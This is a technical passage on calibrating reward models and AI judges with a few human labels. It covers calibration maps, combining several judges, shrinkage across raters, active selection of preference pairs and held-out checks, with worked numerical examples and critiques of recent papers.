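The anchors improved every figure in the table, though accuracy rose much less on PPE-P than on RewardBench. Even with anchors, the HelpSteer3 model's log loss on PPE-P was worse than 0.693, the loss from always predicting 0.5. The variance therefore didn't prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

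Part of the improvement may come from the extra information about quality in an AI judge's ratings, rather than from identifying the variance. That information would probably help an ordinary Bradley-Terry model too. The proof also assumes that the anchor labels and the preferences reflect the same varying human opinions. If the anchors come from a single judge, s partly measures how hard that judge's ratings are to predict. Anchor labels from several people per response would fit the theory better.

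Even with ideal anchors, s would describe disagreement among people. A developer would still need an ensemble or a posterior over the network's weights to find out how uncertain the estimate of r is.

### A Beta distribution from a few demonstrations

The in-context reward model (ICRM) of Hong and colleagues reads N labelled comparisons, or demonstrations, in its prompt and gives a Beta distribution over the preference probability for a new pair of responses. The network outputs a utility u and a confidence value c for each response. The mean of the distribution is σ(u_A − u_B), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and its concentration increases with both confidence values.

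Training on many such prompts minimises

−(average of log z) + (λ / N) × KL divergence from the uniform distribution

where z is the probability of the observed choice, averaged over the Beta distribution. More demonstrations weaken the pull towards the uniform distribution. Adapting to a new user costs only a longer prompt, and about two-thirds of the accuracy gain on RM-Bench came from the first eight demonstrations.

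The concentration looks like a measure of evidence, because starting from a uniform prior and observing k labels on one pair gives an exact Beta posterior with concentration 2 + k. The ICRM loss is lowest when the concentration is 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of demonstrations. With Hong and colleagues' preferred λ of 0.1, eight demonstrations give a target of 82, so the loss trains the model to be as confident as if it had observed 80 labels on the new pair itself. With λ at 1, the same demonstrations would count as eight labels.

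Disagreement among people doesn't change this target. If a share q of them choose response A, the loss is lowest for a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + qN/λ and 1 + (1 − q)N/λ, which add up to 2 + N/λ. The formal and casual pair and the legal pair would have the same target concentration, even if no demonstration concerned law. A fully trained model's concentration would therefore depend on the length of the prompt and the developer's choice of λ. A real network may fall short of the target by different amounts on different pairs, but the loss doesn't train it to be less confident when the demonstrations are irrelevant.

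Hong and colleagues report a calibration error, which fell from 0.099 with eight demonstrations to 0.076 with 64. To measure it, they reverse a share of the demonstrations and check whether the model follows the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. This differs from calibration in the usual sense. If 30% of the demonstrations are reversed, a model with the right probabilities might give the original preference a 70% chance on every pair. It would then favour the original preference on every pair, whereas the test requires it to follow the reversed one on 30% of them. Over the full range of shares, such a model would have an error of about 0.2, higher than ICRM's. The test also uses only the mean of the Beta distribution, so it provides no evidence about the concentration.

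A developer can test the concentration by replacing the demonstrations with an equal number from an unrelated subject. If the concentration stays the same while accuracy falls, it doesn't measure what the model has learned about the new pair.

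## Correcting an existing reward model or AI judge with a few human labels

Many developers start with a scorer they can't easily retrain, such as a downloaded reward model or an AI judge (a language model asked to compare or score responses). They can leave the scorer unchanged and use a few human labels to fit a map from its margins to preference probabilities. Most such maps have one to three parameters, so fitting takes well under a second. It also needs no access to the scorer's weights or training data. The map changes only the confidence of each prediction, whereas adding a correction to an existing model's reward can also change which response scores higher.

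### Four maps

Let m be the scorer's margin for response A over response B, and p = σ(m) the implied probability that A is preferred. If an AI judge outputs a probability directly, its margin is log(p / (1 − p)).

| Method | Corrected probability that A wins | Fitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(m / T) | T |
| Platt scaling | σ(am + b) | a, b |
| Beta calibration | σ(a log p + b log(1 − p) + c) | a, b, c |
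| Isotonic regression | any function that never falls as m rises | one value per step |

Temperature scaling makes the scorer less confident when the temperature is above 1. Platt scaling adds a shift, and beta calibration can also adjust probabilities near 0 differently from those near 1. For these three methods, the developer picks the values that minimise log loss on the human labels. Isotonic regression sorts the pairs by margin and starts with each label as its own prediction. It then averages neighbouring predictions wherever they fall as the margin rises, and repeats this until none fall, which produces a step function.

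The ends of the staircase are unreliable. If people agree with the scorer on the pair with the largest margin, the top step is exactly 1, however many labels there are. When people agree with the scorer 70% of the time at every margin, this happens in 70% of datasets. If people then disagree with the scorer on a later pair that falls on that step, the log loss is infinite.

### Why unordered pairs need no intercept

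It is usually arbitrary which response a dataset calls A. If A has a 70% chance of beating B, swapping the names must give 30%. Under Platt scaling, a swap changes m to −m, so the map has to satisfy

σ(−am + b) = 1 − σ(am + b) = σ(−am − b)

This holds only if the intercept b is zero. For beta calibration, the same requirement gives b = −a and c = 0. Both methods then reduce to temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Isotonic regression becomes symmetric if the developer enters every pair in both orders, with opposite labels.

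Suppose 50 people compare equally good responses in random order, and 28 choose the first. Platt scaling fits an intercept of 0.24, which gives the first response a 56% chance of winning. If the order is swapped, the other response also gets 56%, so the two probabilities add up to 112%. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time.

An intercept does much more damage if the dataset always lists the correct response first. This probably happened in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), which combines the verdicts of 38 to 174 AI judges and reward models. Its labels come from the answer keys of four benchmarks, not from new human votes. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, beta calibration raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%. Every corrected probability was above 0.8, so the calibrated verdicts favored the same side in every pair. They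 could be right 99.9% of the time only if nearly all the correct answers were on that side.

Li warns that isotonic regression and beta calibration without a penalty on its parameters overfit, citing a log loss of 0.001 on held-out pairs. That is the lowest possible loss when probabilities can't go above 0.999, whereas overfitting normally makes held-out loss worse. If all the labels are the same, a map that always predicts that label is correct, so these results don't test the warning. The warning is still sensible for small datasets, given how isotonic regression treats the largest margins.

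The paper's main recommendation is to keep weak judges, because the calibrated loss was lower with all the judges than with only the best five. That comparison used beta calibration with an intercept, so it has the same problem. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on how the labels are coded, because a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time once the developer reverses the weaker judge's verdicts.

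### Fifty labels at a margin of 4

Suppose a scorer gives its preferred response a margin of 4 in each of 50 unrelated pairs, which corresponds to a predicted 98% chance that people prefer that response. People agree with the scorer on 35 pairs, or 70%. The best temperature T lowers the predicted probability to 70%, so σ(4/T) = 0.7, which gives 4/T = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and T ≈ 4.7.

The standard error of the corrected log-odds is 1/√(50 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.31, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 1.45 in log-odds, or from 56% to 81% in probability. Fifty labels are more than enough to reject the original 98%, but not enough to tell whether the scorer is barely better than chance or fairly good. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side would take about 320 labels.

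All of these labels have the same margin, so predictions at other margins depend on the assumed shape of the map. The table compares temperature scaling with the earlier model of careless answers, which does not change the scorer's margins and here assumes that annotators press the wrong button 29% of the time. Both maps are symmetric and fit the 50 labels equally well.

| Margin | Original probability | Temperature scaling | Careless answers |
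|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 84% | 71% |

Developers should therefore label pairs with a range of margins. When there are very few labels, they also need a prior on 1/T, because the labels may all agree with the scorer. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which makes every prediction certain. Unanimous labels caused the same problem for a reward head without a prior.

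### How many labels each map needs

Temperature scaling has no intercept, so its results in Li's experiments don't depend on which side the correct answers are on. The table shows log loss on held-out pairs. LLMBar is a benchmark for judging how well responses follow instructions.

| Labels used to fit the temperature | JudgeBench | RewardBench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.230 | 0.413 | 0.768 |
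| 20 | 0.567 | 0.288 | 0.431 |
| 50 | 0.552 | 0.241 | 0.387 |
| 150 | 0.547 | 0.233 | 0.376 |

The original probabilities were far too confident, probably because the method adds up the judges' evidence as if they made independent mistakes. Correcting them with 20 labels removed most of the excess loss, and going from 50 to 150 made little difference. The method had also used labels to estimate each judge's accuracy, so it needs more labels in total than these counts. On JudgeBench, assigning every favoured response a 74% chance of being the right choice would give a log loss of 0.57. Even with 150 labels, the scaled margins did only slightly better, so the size of a margin was little help in telling which verdicts were right.

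More flexible maps can use more labels. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares two of them for a judge that scores single responses from 1 to 5. A Bayesian linear corrector assumes that the reference score is normally distributed around α + βj, where j is the judge's score, with weak priors on α, β and the noise. A neural flow moves each score along a path to its corrected value, and a small network sets the speed at every point. The flow can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

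The reference scores are averages of GPT-4's ratings for four qualities, not human ratings. Morandi generated the judge's scores from these averages with a formula that lowers and compresses the scale, makes it nonlinear, raises the scores of some wordy answers and adds noise. The test set has 200 examples. The last column of the table is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of corrected and reference scores, and lower is better.

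| Corrector | Training examples | Average error | Correlation with reference | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Neural flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Bayesian linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

With 100 examples, the linear corrector matched the distribution of scores better, but the flow had a lower average error and a higher correlation. With 1,500 examples, the flow did better on every metric. The linear corrector did not improve with the extra examples because a straight line can't fit the curve in the formula.

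The linear corrector's one advantage at 100 examples may have been luck. When Morandi refitted it on 50 random versions of the data, its divergence averaged 0.060, about the same as the flow's 0.058. The flow's figures come from a single run, so it isn't clear how much they vary. The flow's advantage at 1,500 examples also depends on a bend that Morandi included because a line can't fit it, and a real judge's errors might be closer to linear.

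If the linear corrector's posterior gives an appreciable probability to β below 0.3, the judge's scores barely follow the reference scores. Morandi recommends investigating the judge's prompt in that case, since no correction will help.

An intercept α is harmless when the target is a score for one response, because it cancels when the developer subtracts two corrected scores. A curved map makes sense for a judge with a fixed 1-to-5 scale, but a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Applying a curved map to those scores would make the corrected margins depend on the constants, so the developer should apply it to the margins instead.

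### Combining several AI judges

AI judges can compare the same responses thousands of times at little cost, but their shared preferences may differ from people's. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the judges' verdicts to reduce the unknown human scores to a few numbers, then estimates those numbers from human labels.

They first remove each judge's bias towards one position. For judge k, the log-odds of preferring item i to item j are

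s_ki − s_kj + a b_k

where s_ki is the judge's score for item i, and a is 1 if item i appears first and −1 if it appears second. The intercept b_k is legitimate here because it describes a known display order and changes sign with it. Predictions then use only the scores. The simplest way to separate b_k from the scores is to show the judge some pairs in both orders.

Averaging a judge's probabilities over the two orders makes it underconfident. Suppose the score difference and the position effect are both 2 in log-odds. The judge prefers the better response with probability 0.98 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. The average is 0.74, while removing the position effect gives σ(2) = 0.88. Averaging the log-odds instead also gives 0.88.

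Next, Cai and colleagues model each judge's scores as a multiple of one shared list of scores, μ, plus a few patterns on which the judges disagree. The simplest version assumes that the human scores are cμ for some number c, so human labels are needed only to estimate c. With 20 items, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would have to estimate 19 free scores.

This restriction helps only if μ is close enough to people's preferences. Let N be the number of items, d the number of coordinates to estimate, and n the number of human labels. Let Δ be the extra log loss per comparison when the human scores are forced into the restricted form and fitted as well as possible. For large n, the expected excess loss is approximately

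- Δ + d/(2n) with the restriction
- (N − 1)/(2n) without it

The restriction therefore reduces the expected loss when

nΔ < (N − 1 − d) / 2

With 20 items and one coordinate, the right-hand side is 9. For 300 human labels, Δ must be below 0.03, which is about the loss from predicting 50% when people split 62 to 38. For 3,000 labels, it must be below 0.003, which corresponds to a split of 54 to 46. An imperfect consensus among judges that helps when labels are scarce can therefore do harm once there are plenty. The formula also assumes that the judges' shared scores are known exactly.

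Developers don't know Δ in advance, so Cai and colleagues also propose a compromise, which minimises the log loss on human labels plus λ times the log loss on the judges' verdicts. A very large λ keeps the judges' shared scores fixed, while setting λ = 0 removes the judges' verdicts from the loss. They choose λ with an approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation on the human labels.

The tests on real data use human votes, but they rank chatbots rather than individual responses. The largest ranks 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, using about 300,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges. Even with few human labels, the method's ranking agreed well with the ranking from held-out human votes. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the human labels alone needed 800 labels to give finite estimates in every split of the data. In simulations with ten items and at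 most 200 human labels, fixing the judges' shared scores reduced the excess loss by a factor of 8 to 14.

Individual responses are a harder case because each new response needs its own judge scores. A developer could have three judges score both responses in every pair and fit one weight per judge to the human labels, without an intercept. This leaves three unknowns, but the weighted scores still have to be close to people's preferences. In the simulations, the method's 95% intervals for differences between human scores contained the true difference close to 95% of the time. The tests on real votes did not check the intervals.

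### Differences between raters

One map for everyone can be wrong for a person who uses the scale differently. Fitting a separate map for each person needs many labels, so a common compromise is shrinkage, which moves each person's estimate towards the average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to ratings from 0 to 100. The model for rater j is

rating = α_j × reward + β_j + noise

where the slope α_j is how strongly the rater responds to differences in reward and the offset β_j is how generous the rater is. Each shrunken estimate is

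ω_j × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω_j) × (population average),  with  ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V_j is the sampling variance of rater j's own estimate. The method estimates τ² by subtracting the average V_j from the observed variance between raters. When rater j has given few ratings, V_j is large, so the result stays near the population average.

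PRISM, the main dataset, has ratings from people in 75 countries. The estimated variance of their offsets is 116, and the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5. With five ratings from a person, the estimate of that person's offset has a sampling variance of about 23.5²/5 = 110, so ω_j is 0.51. If those ratings are on average 20 points higher than expected, the method adds about 10 points to the person's predicted ratings. With 20 ratings and the same average difference, ω_j rises to 0.81 and the method adds about 16 points.

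Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters, predicting ratings that the fit had not used.

| Correction | Root-mean-square error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one shared line for everyone. The reduction was 5.88% when the test ratings came from conversations not used in the fit, which is closer to how a developer would use the method. Shrinkage did better than the shared line with five or more ratings per person, but worse with about three. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to match the shared line. Even with all the ratings, shrinkage made predictions worse for 28% of raters, because some people really are unusual.

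Most of this improvement doesn't carry over to preference labels, because it came from shrinking the offsets, which cancel in the margin. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes, which remain in the margin, reduced it by 0.74%. The accuracy of pairwise predictions stayed at 68.3%. Their log loss fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of raters accounted for the gain.

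For preference labels, the equivalent is to shrink each person's slope, 1/T. Suppose people in general agree with the scorer 70% of the time at a margin of 4, and individuals' log-odds of agreeing vary around the corresponding value with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new person agrees on 9 of 10 pairs at that margin. Their own log-odds are 2.20, with a sampling variance of about 1.1, so ω is 0.18. The shrunken log-odds are 1.10, which gives a 75% probability of agreement instead of 90%.

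### What a map cannot repair

All the symmetric maps discussed here leave the order of the responses unchanged, unless people disagree with the scorer so often that the fit reverses every preference. In the 50-label example, the scorer still picks the wrong response in 30% of pairs after temperature scaling, and best-of-n sampling still chooses the same response. The scorer's mistakes also remain in RLHF, but they shift the language model less because dividing the rewards by 4.7 has the same effect as increasing the penalty τ.

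A map that uses only the margin also can't correct errors that vary by prompt. Suppose 25 of the 50 pairs are about programming and 25 about medicine. People agree with the scorer on 23 of the programming pairs and 12 of the medical ones. The overall rate is still 70%, so the map gives 70% for both subjects, but the observed rates are 92% and 48%. If medical questions later make up 80% of the prompts, people will agree with the scorer only about 57% of the time.

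Fitting a separate temperature for each subject would help, but the intervals are wide, at roughly 73% to 98% for programming and 30% to 67% for medicine. With many subjects, the developer can shrink the subjects' slopes towards a common value, as with raters.

Cai and colleagues found this problem in the Chatbot Arena data. For non-English prompts, a statistical test rejected the judges' shared scores as a description of human preferences in every split where they could run it with the full set of labels. Refitting the shared scores to non-English prompts removed the mismatch.

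The map can also include a feature besides the score. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, correct an AI judge's scores with isotonic regression and optionally include response length, because judges often favour long answers. For pairs, the feature should be the difference in length between the two responses, which keeps the map symmetric. The correction can then change which response wins, but it only fixes errors related to the chosen feature.

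Landesberg and Narayan also test whether a map still works for a new language model. They collect a few reference labels for the new model's responses and check whether the average difference between the labels and the corrected scores is zero. In their experiment, GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. The map passed for three new configurations and failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose responses it overrated by 0.31 on average. However, positive and negative errors can cancel in this test, so the map in the programming and medicine example would pass with an average difference of zero.

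## Choosing which pairs people should label

A developer who can pay for 300 labels often has thousands of unlabelled pairs to choose from. The simplest plan is to label a random sample. Active learning instead uses the current reward model to pick the pairs whose labels should improve it most, retrains the model on the new labels, and repeats. Random choice has been surprisingly hard to beat, partly because labels can't always reduce the model's uncertainty about a pair.

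### Scoring a pair

Let p_θ be the probability that reward function θ gives to the first response, and p̄ its average over the posterior. The entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. Three common scores for a pair are

- total uncertainty: h(p̄)
- disagreement: the variance of p_θ over the posterior
- information gain: h(p̄) − (average over θ of h(p_θ))

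With an ensemble, θ ranges over the members. Information gain, also known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), subtracts the label noise that would remain if the reward function were known from the total uncertainty about the label. The difference is the expected reduction in the posterior's entropy.

| What the plausible reward functions predict | Total uncertainty | Disagreement | Information gain |
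|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Half give 0.9, half give 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| Half give 0.6, half give 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.01 | 0.03 bits |
| Half give 0.99, half give 0.79 | 0.50 bits | 0.01 | 0.09 bits |

The formal and casual responses belong in the top row. Every plausible reward function already predicts an even split, so another label would add no information. The two answers about Icelandic law are more like the next row. A label there would still be somewhat noisy, with an entropy of h(0.9) = 0.47 bits, so it would provide 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both pairs, so it can't be used to choose between them. The last two rows have the same disagreement, but a label provides three times as much information where the labels are less noisy.

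For a linear head with a Laplace approximation, a similar score follows from the Hessian H. Labelling a pair with feature difference d adds p(1 − p)ddᵀ to H, which multiplies its determinant by

1 + p(1 − p)v

where v is the variance of the margin. Maximising the determinant is called D-optimal design, and Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer of a reward model. The score favours pairs with uncertain margins and unpredictable answers. Half the base-2 logarithm of this factor is the information gain under the normal approximation, but it is only good for ranking pairs. At p = 0.5 and v = 4 it gives 0.50 bits, when the exact value is 0.33, and at v = 64 it gives 2 bits, more than any yes-or-no answer can carry.

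People usually label in batches, and pairs that score well individually may be near-copies of each other. Two labels on the legal pair provide 0.74 bits in total, of which the second adds only 0.21. This overlap is easy to account for with the determinant because the update to H doesn't depend on the answer. After picking each pair, the developer adds its term to H and rescores the rest. In the example with v = 4, picking one pair reduces an identical pair's variance to 2 before anyone labels either pair.

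### 4,096 chosen labels and no gain

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving tested active learning on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model had 417 million parameters and chose 4,096 labels from a pool of 92,858. For each label, they drew 16 pairs at random and took the one that scored highest. They tried three rules:

- the pair with a predicted probability closest to 0.5
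- the pair with the greatest variance in probability across the ensemble
- the pair with the highest reward according to a randomly chosen member, a method called Thompson sampling

None did significantly better than random choice over five runs.

The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated when it trained on the full dataset, so they could not be the problem. To look for another cause, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions and compared each pair's estimated epistemic uncertainty with the actual error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42.

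They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained language model. Fine-tuning works with few labels because it stays close to that model, which limits how much the members can disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy share errors, which supports this explanation.

A correlation of 0.36 is better than it sounds. Error is partly luck, so even an exact posterior would sometimes give the right answer on a pair with high uncertainty. If the standard deviations of the margins typically varied by a factor of 1.5 from pair to pair, an exact posterior would reach a correlation of only about 0.4. A better choice of 4,096 pairs also could not have raised accuracy much, because the same size of model agreed with people on just 62% of test pairs even when trained on all 92,858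 labels.

### Later tests on language models

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the same human labels to train an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. Choosing pairs by information gain again did no better than choosing at random on the Reddit posts, even with a language model of 140 billion parameters. They attribute this to redundancy, because only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct. When they added a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen, the model needed 33% fewer labels than with random choice to reach the same log-likelihood. On news articles, which it had not trained on, it needed 68% fewer.

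All of these networks shared one pretrained model, so shared pretraining doesn't rule out a gain. But redundancy is a less convincing explanation for the 2022 result, because drawing 16 fresh candidates for every label already prevents most near-copies.

Label noise probably matters more. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check each step of a mathematical solution. They obtained labels for a solution only if the model's average confidence in some step was below 95% or its ensemble heads, which again shared one network, disagreed. With half the labels, the model matched training on all 100,000 solutions and scored 3.3 points higher than random selection with the same labeling budget. But whether a step is correct has a definite answer, and the labels came from an AI model, so a probability near 0.5 mostly meant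 that the model being trained had something to learn, whereas with human preferences it often means that people disagree. *ActiveDPO* (2025) likewise predicts that selection methods will perform about equally on very noisy data.

Several other methods have beaten random choice by measuring uncertainty in a single network:

- Shen and colleagues compared eight scoring rules on two datasets and three language models. The two versions of D-optimal design performed best and most consistently.
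- Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, use the gradient of the language model's own implied reward. Their score is the linearised margin variance from Laplace-LoRA with every Hessian weight set to 1. They normalise the gradients because long responses have smaller ones, which would otherwise bias the selection towards short answers.
- Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, trained a linear head on frozen embeddings, with human labels in batches of 50. Their score is the half-width of the margin's confidence interval minus the absolute margin, so it favours pairs whose winner is still in doubt.

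In Zhao and Jun's tests, D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while choosing pairs with predicted probabilities near 0.5 started slowly and caught up. Their score combining the two was the most accurate throughout, but it is designed to identify the winner of every pair, which is different from calibration. For example, a pair with a true margin of 0.1 has a probability of 0.525. It takes many labels to establish which response people prefer, yet predicting 0.5 would add only about 0.001 to the log loss.

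The largest comparison is less encouraging for rules based on uncertainty. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses from 30 language models and used each rule to pick one pair per prompt for an AI judge to label. They then trained a new reward model on each dataset. The table shows each model's gain on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, over a starting score of 0.290. They treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

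| Pair chosen for each prompt | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 |
| Widest range of plausible preference probabilities | 0.297 |
| The best responses under two random draws of the reward | 0.224 |
| The best response under one draw, the worst under another | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.339 |

Choosing pairs in which both responses were predicted to be excellent did worse than choosing at random, because it produced close comparisons with noisy labels. The best rules chose pairs with a large predicted gap between the responses, although labels for such pairs carry little information if the prediction is right. Melikidze and colleagues think clear contrasts give a cleaner training signal. They don't report calibration, and a model trained mostly on lopsided pairs may be too confident about close ones. In reward modelling, the selected data also matched the original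 dataset of about 60,000 pairs only when it reached 40,000 pairs.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from selecting pairs rather than sampling them at random when training language models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on AI-labelled preferences. Selection made each cycle about 20 times as long, though it kept one small model from losing general ability in some runs. The selection rule favoured varied responses and large reward margins but used no posterior, so the results provide little evidence on whether good uncertainty estimates would help.

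How well active selection works also depends on how uncertainty is estimated. In Zhou and Biyik's robot tests, active selection beat random choice with ensembles, the Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling, but not with dropout or PreferenceEKF. The 100-label result on convincing arguments doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

These studies suggest that shared pretraining is at most part of the explanation. Selecting pairs helps most when the labels have almost no noise or when the selection rule forces variety among the pairs. With ordinary human preferences, selection often saves no labels, and saving a third of them is a good result.

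### Adding labels from a biased AI judge

Developers can add cheap labels from an AI judge, but selecting pairs can magnify the judge's biases. In the earlier example, a calibrated scorer's errors on programming and medical pairs cancelled in an equal mix. If a selection rule picks mostly medical pairs, the errors no longer cancel, and a reward model trained on the scorer's labels will learn its mistakes about medicine.

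Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, estimate the bias and the human reward together. For a pair with feature difference d, they assume

- human log-odds: d · w
- judge log-odds: d · w + u · a

where w holds the human reward weights, u describes the features that sway the judge but not people, and a is the strength of each bias. A judge label now provides information about both w and a. Let A be the total information about w if the bias were known, D the information about a, and C the overlap between them. The information about w that remains once the bias has to be estimated is

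I = A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

Suppose the human reward depends only on whether a response cites a source, while the judge also favours the longer response by an unknown amount. If the response with the source is longer in every selected pair, the judge's labels can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of length, and I is zero. If it is longer in half the pairs and shorter by the same amount in the other half, C is zero and the judge's labels lose no information. A split of three to one loses a quarter of the information, assuming all the labels are equally noisy. An ordinary D-optimal rule for w would rate all three selections equally.

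The method chooses pairs that minimise ½ tr(G I⁻¹). The matrix G measures how much an error in each reward weight would change the behaviour of a language model trained on that reward, so the method uses few labels to reduce errors that would hardly affect that behaviour.

Du and colleagues tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 17 AI judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret in the table measures how much the resulting language model's choices would differ from those under a reference reward fitted to separate human data.

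| How they chose the pairs for the judge | Regret (thousandths) | Log loss on human votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge labels, human labels only | 18.25 | 0.6829 | 56.8% |
| Probability closest to 0.5 | 13.42 | 0.6784 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 0.6727 | 58.2% |
| Same criterion, treating the bias as known | 2.81 | 0.6705 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 0.6703 | 58.2% |
| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 0.6699 | 58.3% |

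Adjusting for bias reduced regret by 29% compared with treating the bias as known, and by 19% compared with D-optimal design. It barely improved predictions of people's votes, and none of these models had a much better log loss than always predicting 0.5. Choosing pairs with predicted probabilities near 0.5 was much worse than choosing at random, as expected when answers are noisy.

The method also needs more human data than the label counts include. Du and colleagues used 8,575 earlier comparisons, labelled by both people and judges, to learn which features sway the judges. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, the adjusted method did worse than the unadjusted one when there were few earlier comparisons, equally well with about 960, and better with twice that number. A developer with only a few hundred human labels and no earlier comparisons of this kind should probably use D-optimal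 design.

### What selection does to calibration

Selected labels look like a biased sample, but a Bayesian model can use them without correction if its assumptions are right. The probability of everything the developer observes, given reward function θ, is a product over labels of

P(label i | pair i, θ) × P(choosing pair i | earlier labels)

The choice depends on the earlier labels and the pool of pairs, both of which are known, so the second factor is the same for every θ. It cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving the usual posterior. Classical confidence intervals lack this property. The ones Zhao and Jun use require a choice of pairs that doesn't depend on the labels, so one of their algorithms ends by collecting new labels for all the pairs it selected.

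If the model can't represent people's preferences exactly, choosing which pairs to label changes which parameters fit best, because the selected pairs count for more than typical ones. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) finds that this bias hurts models with few parameters, such as linear regression, but can help neural networks by discouraging overfitting. A head with 20 weights is closer to linear regression, so the bias is more likely to hurt it.

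Selecting uncertain pairs can distort calibration and test sets more than training sets. Suppose the response a reward model scores higher leads by 3 points in 80% of pairs, where people prefer it 95% of the time, and by 1 point in the other 20%, where people prefer it 55% of the time. A rule that selects uncertain pairs will pick only from the 20%. A test on those labels would report 55% accuracy, but the model's accuracy across all pairs is 87%. Temperature scaling fitted to those labels would set σ(1/T) = 0.55, and the same temperature would lower the prediction for pairs with a 3-point margin from 95%, which was about right, to 65%.

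Choosing pairs for their uncertainty also biases agreement rates. Two annotators will agree less often on these pairs than on typical ones, so a prior variance based on that agreement would be too small.

Weighting can correct the estimates if the developer picked pairs at random with known, unequal probabilities. A pair with a 1-in-50 chance of selection then counts ten times as much as one with a 1-in-5 chance. If the developer always takes the highest-scoring pair, the others have no chance of selection, and weighting can't make up for their missing labels. Even the right weights don't make training labels suitable for testing. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) separates the bias due to selection from the bias due to overfitting, which remains whenever a model is judged on labels it has learned from.

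### Dividing a small budget

Developers can't try several selection rules and keep the best one. As Siddhant and Lipton (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, point out, a single run uses up the whole labelling budget. In their own tests on other language tasks, information gain beat random choice throughout, a record that has not carried over to preferences. A cautious plan therefore keeps most of the labels random. For 300 labels, a reasonable division is:

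1. Set aside 100 random pairs for calibration and testing before any selection starts, and never train on them.
2. Use 100 more random pairs, each with a different prompt, to fit the first model.
3. Choose 40 pairs by p(1 − p)v, updating H after each pick and taking at most one pair per prompt.
4. Have a second person label 20 of those 40 pairs.
5. Spend the last 40 labels according to how often the two people agreed.

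Two people should agree on about 16 of the 20 pairs if the rule is finding pairs like the legal one, where the true probability is 0.9 or 0.1, but on only about 10 if it is finding pairs that divide people evenly. In the second case, the last 40 pairs should be random too. With fewer than about 100 labels in total, the scores depend mostly on the prior, so random pairs with varied prompts are safer from the start.

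## Checking calibration when held-out labels are scarce

The 100 random pairs in the plan above are enough to detect severe overconfidence in a reward model, but too few to confirm that it is well calibrated. With so few labels, a perfectly calibrated model and one whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points often give similar results. Expected calibration error, the most common measure, also makes a perfectly calibrated model look poorly calibrated at this sample size.

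### Splitting the data

The developer should split the data by prompt, not by pair, before fitting anything. If a prompt has three labelled comparisons and two of them are in the training set, the third partly tests memorization. Feature selection, the choice of prior variance, temperature scaling and any other fitting step that uses labels must use only the training set.

If a reward model will predict the choices of new people, its test set needs to come from raters who labelled none of the training pairs. The same raters can label both the training and test sets if the model will serve those raters on new prompts.

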